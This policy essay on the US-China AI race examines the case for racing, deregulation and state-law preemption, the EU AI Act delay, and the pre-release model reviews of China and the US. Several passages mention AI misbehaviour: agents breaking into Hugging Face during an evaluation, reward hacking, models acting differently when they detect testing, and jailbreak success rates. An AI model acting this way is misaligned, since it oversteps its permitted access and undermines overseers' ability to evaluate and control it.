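A secret program would not appear in public documents, though one large enough to overtake the United States would probably need data centers visible in satellite images. The state's intentions may also matter less than both sides assume. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier without a national AGI project, so the United States can't count on Beijing's lack of interest to keep China behind.

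The claim that China will do this "whatever others do" is harder to defend. Chan says American technology controls under Trump and then Biden led Beijing to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

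Anthropic's own account also weakens the claim. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close largely by distilling American models and using American chips. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, because a company can only distill a model that already exists. An American slowdown would then slow China too, though nobody knows by how much. A faster American pace would give Chinese companies better models to learn from, unless the US government could cut off their access.

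### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and coerce everyone else. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this need. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, so that neither a coup nor an uprising could succeed and a dictatorship could become permanent. He says he favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies leave room to correct mistakes.

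China's record supports part of this fear. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the authorities have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. But they did this without leading the world in AI. China can use near-frontier models for repression at home whether American models are three or 24 months ahead, so an American lead would do little for people in Xinjiang.

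Keeping pace could do more to limit Chinese power abroad. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. The Party could have used that system against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

Chinese developers also do less to prevent misuse. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

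Those figures are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligent system, since no company has shown that it can control one. American companies have had serious failures as well. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. China's ruling party also tolerates no rivals, which gives it its own motive to stop an AI it can't control.

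Rendall and colleagues also object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could create a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner's case for democracy depends on elections, courts and a free press still being able to restrain a government that controls such a system. An American lead is therefore preferable only while those checks work, and weakening them to gain speed undermines the reason for wanting the lead.

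### What speed buys and what it costs

The last premise is a comparison of risks. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points, and that losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the chance of losing control. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the limit would be 20 points. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses the argument needs some estimate of each.

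Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would reduce both dangers. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safer, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He says a two-year lead might leave time for this, but a two-month lead would not. He regards an early treaty as fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break away and reach superintelligence first. Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. In formal models of races, too, a leader who is far ahead can take more care.

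This plan works only if the lead is long enough and the government is willing to give it up. If the lead is three to seven months, Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that the government is willing. They write that the Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its aim but has shown little concern for alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals that people intend. Officials who value the lead for its own sake will be slow to give up any of it.

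Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race to superintelligence, one of which is that the United States might lose. The United States is winning now, but China is not yet making an all-out effort. If a policy provoked China into making one, the United States might no longer win.

Another danger is war. Governments might hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time in a crisis. They would also struggle to judge which side was stronger, because AI can't be counted like missiles and a hidden cyberattack might already have disabled one side's weapons, so both could go to war expecting to win. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, perhaps by striking data centers. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would, among them that both sides have nuclear weapons and that politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.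 But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

This creates a problem for the strongest version of the case for racing, because a more decisive prize gives the country that is behind more reason to stop the leader by force. If Aschenbrenner is right about military dominance, both the benefit of winning and the danger of trying to win are greater. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that even a preventive war that went well for the United States would probably be extremely expensive, so showing restraint serves American interests, whatever it does for China.

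The third danger is loss of control. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behavior they want, but the systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A race would leave less time to solve these problems, draw money and people away from safety research, and encourage secrecy. Rendall and colleagues don't claim that disaster is certain, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

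Unlike other parts of the competition, safety research can benefit a country that gives its results away, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

A country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival rather than hurrying. Most of Anthropic's proposals would do this. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation have drawbacks, but they would not require American companies to skip any tests. Someone could therefore accept everything Anthropic says about China and still oppose looser safety rules at home.

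### Who promotes the idea of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) traces how American technology companies have used the race story. The Transformer article, which one of the four wrote, covers much of the same history. The story took hold in 2017, after China published its national AI plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

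Military suppliers gave similar warnings. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

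*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. In one hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked senators to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

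Companies use the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view of how to beat China suits its business, so officials cannot use that goal alone to decide which company to believe.

This history shows who has used the race story and what they gained, but not how many of these decisions officials would have made anyway. The story may also be true even if the people telling it benefit from it. The critics have ties of their own. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that the article describes as shaping the Biden administration's thinking, so the article criticizes work that its own funder supported.

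Some people without AI products to sell also take the rivalry seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who found Biden's senior officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. Officials using the race only as a slogan would have had little reason to stress it in private. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives more weight to the companies and says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American firms.

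Anthropic has an interest in this debate, so its claims are best checked against other sources where possible. It says Huawei will produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much. The promised lead of 12 to 24 months deserves more doubt, because Anthropic's policy requests depend on it. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but does not show how that would translate into a lead of that length.

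### Which premises carry the argument

The case for staying ahead rests mainly on the premises that leading in AI brings a large advantage and that China could use that advantage to do harm. Both hold in a limited form. Advanced AI is likely to bring large military and economic gains, even if they don't last, and a Chinese lead would make it harder for other countries to resist pressure from Beijing.

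The premise about China's intentions is sound enough to justify preparation, because capable Chinese companies want to build AGI and Beijing could decide to back them. It doesn't justify treating an all-out Chinese effort as inevitable, since Beijing has changed course in response to American policy before.

The weakest premise is that moving faster improves the odds by more than it adds risk. This holds only if the lead is long enough to allow time for safety work, the government is willing to use it for that, and the rival doesn't respond by speeding up or attacking. None of these conditions is assured in late 2026. The argument is a good reason for the United States to protect its advantages in chips and research, but a much weaker reason to cut the testing that its lead is supposed to make possible.

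## Loosening rules to speed deployment

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense, to make companies report the training of very large models and share their safety test results with the government. This was the only federal safety rule specific to frontier models, and no binding rule has replaced it. By mid-2026, Trump's administration was asking to see new models before release, under a framework it called voluntary.

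Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered officials to write a plan to enhance "America's global AI dominance," according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, a law firm's guide to his AI orders. The White House published the AI Action Plan that July under the subtitle "Winning the Race." Under the plan, agencies were to find rules that hinder AI, review investigations the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened under Biden, and keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan did not itself repeal anything. Nor did it treat all government scrutiny as a handicap, since CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks. The plan is still administration policy.

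### The fight over state laws

With few federal rules left to remove, the administration and its allies in Congress turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that state rules would help China win. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass one (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Trump warned that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard. That attempt also failed.

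Soon after the defeat in Congress, Trump acted alone, signing an executive order to preempt state AI laws on December 11, 2025 (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The order does not mention China by name, but it describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of Trump's three complaints about state laws, only the first has much to do with speed. It was that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. The other two were that some laws force ideological bias into models and that some reach beyond the state's borders.

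The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It told other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. It also directed White House advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for topics such as child safety and data centers. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force can still sue over a law on an exempt topic.

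The order could not override state laws, because doing so (known as preemption) takes a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. As of November 29, 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the FTC proposed another way to override state laws, based on the federal ban on deception. For example, if a bank's AI model rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often, the bank might adjust the scores to comply with a state law against discrimination. On the FTC's theory, the adjusted scores might deceive customers, in which case federal law would override the state law. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies they could face federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to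 comply with state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The FTC's statement is still a proposal, and no court has settled the matter.

The FTC's main example was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination." Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the law no longer existed by then. In May 2026, after xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements." This is the clearest loss of a state rule during the campaign, but federal pressure was not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had postponed it before Trump's order.

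Other states have kept their laws so far. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. xAI challenged the ban as a limit on free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. It is also appealing a decision that left in force a California law requiring companies to disclose what is in their training data, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

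None of these three laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may train it, so they have little connection to the race with China. Colorado's law might have slowed the use of AI in hiring or lending, but a ban on fake nudes seems unlikely to help China catch up.

Congress is now closer to a compromise. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states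 from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws.

A federal floor would protect people in states with weak laws but leave companies with much of the patchwork they complain about. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that a floor may still be the likelier outcome, since Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

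### Europe's delay

The European Union has gone further than Washington in one respect by changing binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These were due to start on August 2, 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It has been in force since July 27, 2026.

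The delay did not cover frontier models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU also added a ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, on AI systems made to produce nude images of people without their consent and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The ban is similar to the kind of law the US Justice Department opposed in Minnesota.

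EU lawmakers' official reason for the delay was that starting on time would have raised compliance costs too much. Companies were supposed to have technical standards that spell out what the law requires, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many national authorities weren't ready either. None of the regulation's 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, mentions China or the United States.

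Foreign competition was nevertheless part of the political background. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces the proposal partly to a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi warned that heavy regulation could hurt European companies "compared to other blocs." That phrase covers both China and the United States, and nothing in the record suggests that China was the main worry.

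The European Commission estimated that its original proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The final law keeps a weaker version of the duty, so the real saving is probably smaller. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The full estimate is less than 1% of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025, but it leaves out the cost of products that companies delay or abandon, and much of the burden falls on far smaller firms.

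The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. Consumer and civil liberties groups disagreed and opposed the delay. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The standards could cause the same trouble again, since by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

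### China's drive to put AI to use

Much of the case for loosening rules concerns deployment, the spread of AI through the economy. China has an explicit national program for this, AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets of 70% and later 90% adoption refer to smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The plan doesn't define how to measure adoption, so both a phone with a built-in assistant and an automated factory might count.

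Officials are meant to reach the targets mainly by promoting AI, and only to a very small extent by removing rules. The plan calls on them to open up public data, build centers where companies can test AI for a particular industry, write standards and train workers. It also promises financial support.

There is little evidence of what the AI Plus plan has achieved. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI, about 36.5% of the population, in June 2025, two months before the plan. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that China may be years ahead in deployment. It reports that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and has put DeepSeek's models into 260 hospitals. Most of this also began before AI Plus, and the robots and ports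 are due more to decades of investment in manufacturing than to recent AI models.

Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital is a weaker example than Klaassen and McDonald's description suggests. They say it treats thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but in the 2024 paper that introduced the project, the patients were AI agents in a simulation, and the 93% was a score on exam questions about respiratory disease. Klaassen and McDonald add that related tools have since reached real hospitals in Beijing, but they give no measure of how well these work.

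China has done all this while regulating public AI services heavily, including by reviewing chatbots before launch. Its developers are still within months of the frontier, so strict rules alone don't make a country lose the race. But the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a factory can adopt AI without the review that a chatbot needs. And nobody knows how far China would have got with fewer rules.

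### Do rules slow development?

People who want fewer rules can respond to the Chinese example by arguing that Beijing can relax its own rules whenever they get in the way. In 2023 Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI within about three months, whereas an American company that dislikes a state law has to persuade a legislature or win in court. This difference is real, but discretion also makes business harder for companies, and one that cannot predict the rules may be as cautious as one that faces strict rules. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start.

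Washington has some of the same problem. According to the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), Adam Thierer, who favors light regulation, complained in August 2026 of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" by the federal government, no guidance from Congress and 1,800 state bills. Most bills never become law, so the number of rules a company must follow is far smaller. Still, a start-up that sells hiring software in every state could reasonably complain if ten of them required different tests.

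That complaint is much weaker for frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, and frontier models kept improving throughout the law's first year. This is only a mild test of the complaint, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and the largest developers were already publishing safety plans.

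Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order has not visibly widened the American lead. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, and both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were closer to the best closed models at release than R1 had been. The lead might have shrunk faster if the order had stayed, but there is no sign that having to report test results held American companies back.

Rules can slow an industry. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have had little value, and phone apps are very different from frontier models, but the study gives good reason to take the burden on small firms seriously. The evidence on the AI Act itself is less direct.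 Niestadt cites scholars who fear that its transparency duties will hold back innovation and others who think that clear rules will make companies more confident, but the high-risk rules they disagree about have not started to apply.

Klaassen and McDonald argue that safety rules help deployment because people must trust AI before they will use it. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The gap is large, but people may answer such questions less freely in China, and the survey doesn't show that rules create trust. Klaassen and McDonald attribute Chinese trust mostly to people's experience of technology improving their lives, so visible benefits might do more for adoption in America than new safeguards would. Distrust can still slow deployment by leading to lawsuits and local opposition, and a serious accident would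 probably increase both.

They also point out that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most factories and hospitals. If so, cutting a month of safety testing from the newest model would do little to spread AI through a country's economy. A rival's actions are also a poor guide to how fast a developer can safely go. If a laboratory needs six weeks to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, it still needs six weeks after a Chinese company releases a better model.

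Governments can often speed up deployment without dropping a safeguard. Companies in Europe faced higher costs partly because the standards were late. Finishing them on time would have lowered those costs and left the protections in place. Much of China's AI Plus initiative consists of similar work, such as standards, data and training.

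## Government approval before a model is released

While the Trump administration was fighting state AI laws, it was gaining a say over when companies could release new models. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had taken two models offline because of a Commerce Department order, and OpenAI had limited the launch of one of its own at the government's request. China has had similar power over chatbots since 2023, and critics soon accused Washington of copying Beijing.

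### How a Chinese registry became a license

China's system started as a registry. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies had ten working days after launch to register any recommendation algorithm (the software that picks what people see in a news or video app) with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization." Roughly, this means that the algorithm could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, runs the registry. Sheehan (2024) explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Chinese officials register everything from building projects to the colors of cars, normally to keep a record and not to give permission.

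ChatGPT's popularity persuaded regulators that they needed further rules. Their April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August without this wording. Article 17 still requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could sway or mobilize the public, but it doesn't state that either must come before launch.

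In practice, the review became stricter. Sheehan found that officials didn't accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. The rules don't call this acceptance a license, but launching without it is risky because regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) A chatbot maker typically goes through these steps:

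1. It files its algorithm in the 2022 registry, which is mostly a formality.
2. It tests the model itself and submits the results, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data.
3. It gives provincial regulators accounts so that they, or an agency they hire, can try the model before launch.
4. If the regulators dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
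5. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and adds the service to a public list.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether provincial officials run their own tests or only pass documents to Beijing. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners confirm that the double filing still applies (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

No company formally fails, because it can always revise its model and try again. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or tell how long companies wait. This makes it hard to judge how much the review slows companies down, but it hasn't stopped new products from arriving. The CAC had accepted 190 products by August 2024 and 796 by February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October 31 of that year the total was 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*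 (2026). That included 133 accepted in September and October, or about two a day.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this a licensing system. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely register their assessments with a local CAC office. The current rules partly support both views. The developer of an underlying model faces the full review, but another 955 apps, which run on a model that the CAC has already accepted, had only registered locally by the end of October. App stores help with enforcement. Apple now has a page where developers submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

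### What Chinese reviewers look for

Article 4 of China's 2023 rules requires generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values." *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from the standards body National Technical Committee 260, turns this requirement into measurable tests. It lists 31 risks, of which the first eight concern socialist values and include subversion, separatism, harm to the state's image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

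The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. In two more tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept rather than avoid politics altogether.

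The requirements also bar developers from training on any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy." When a company does its assessment in-house, three senior people, including its legal representative, sign the report and are answerable for it. These figures are from 2024, and a national standard on the same subject has since followed. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* translates a draft of that standard.

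The 2024 document also tells developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. A model could meet every numerical requirement and still give useful advice to a bioterrorist if the developer's test questions didn't cover biological weapons.

The exemption for systems that a company doesn't offer to the public also covers research, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without this review. The exemption makes sense for a review designed to control what the public reads, but it leaves out the stage at which a loss of control over the model might begin.

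### The American restrictions of 2026

Concerns about cybersecurity led American officials to consider the same kind of control. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the prospect that criminals or foreign spies with a similar model could break into systems faster than their owners could repair them. By early May, the White House was considering a plan to have the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies examine frontier models before their public release, according to a New York Times report discussed in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

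The order that Trump signed on June 2 was milder. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the government helps choose. The order sets no limit on how long the stage with trusted partners can last, although people often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

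The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, so officials could still use powers they already had under other laws, and they did so ten days later.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos, which only selected customers could use. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone.

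The Commerce Department has not published its letter, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had no export restrictions the day before.

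### The dispute over Fable

The government worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use the hacking skills that Anthropic had tried to block. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust. If that fear was justified, the government had reason to act quickly, because an attacker needs only a short time with a model to find flaws in a power company's software, and withdrawing the model later doesn't undo the damage.

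Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no details and that officials had only described the problem aloud. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. It added that the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

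Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the government released no evidence that outsiders could use to check its claims. The Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, so some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department could have ended this speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it.

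The government loosened the restrictions in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after reviewing the remaining "diversion risks," the chance that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

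Anthropic added safeguards during those weeks, so officials may well have found something worth fixing. That doesn't show they had to take the models away from every user to get it fixed. They might instead have set a deadline or asked Anthropic to block the specific technique.

### From one order to a system

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Both accounts appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially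 lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the model's users.

No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had good reason to treat the request as an order. Two weeks earlier, the government had removed a competitor's best products from the market in a single evening. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. Officials set the standard, choose the early users and tell a company when it can launch to the public.

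The administration completed the "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Uncertainty about sharing could affect safety directly, because Britain's AISI tests American models. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent.

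Whatever the framework contains, it has not stopped developers from releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, five months after the government took Fable 5 offline.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Published rules from 2022 and 2023, which do not openly require a license | No licensing law; a June 2026 order that makes review voluntary, and export control powers that probably come from a 2018 act |
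| Who decides | The CAC, with its provincial offices | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; the Commerce Department can restrict access; nobody outside knows who gives final clearance |
| Scope | Generative AI for the mainland public that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| Published criteria | Yes: 31 risks, with numerical pass marks, though officials can ask for more | No: both the test and the framework are secret |
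| Political content | Central to the review | Not part of the June order; unknown for the framework |
| Appeal | None in the 2023 rules; a company changes its model and tries again | The order gives companies no enforceable rights, and the 2018 act blocks most ordinary court challenges |

China's system is far more intrusive, because it covers over a thousand services and controls what they tell people about their own government. The American system covers a handful of models and, as far as the public record shows, targets a danger that almost any government would want to prevent.

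Yet a Chinese developer knows more about what its reviewers want than an American one does. It can read the list of risks, write the test questions and measure its own score before it files. An American developer can't look up the threshold that makes its model "covered." Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do badly on it and attackers might learn from the questions. Neither risk justifies hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusing a release.

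Neither system, on its published terms, checks whether people could lose control of a model. China's criteria for approval mostly concern content, and the American order concerns hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the American focus as part of a shift from the Biden administration's interest in making AI act on human values toward protecting computer systems from attack. Both governments also review a model mainly when a company is about to release it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule that applies only at launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

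### Is the United States copying China?

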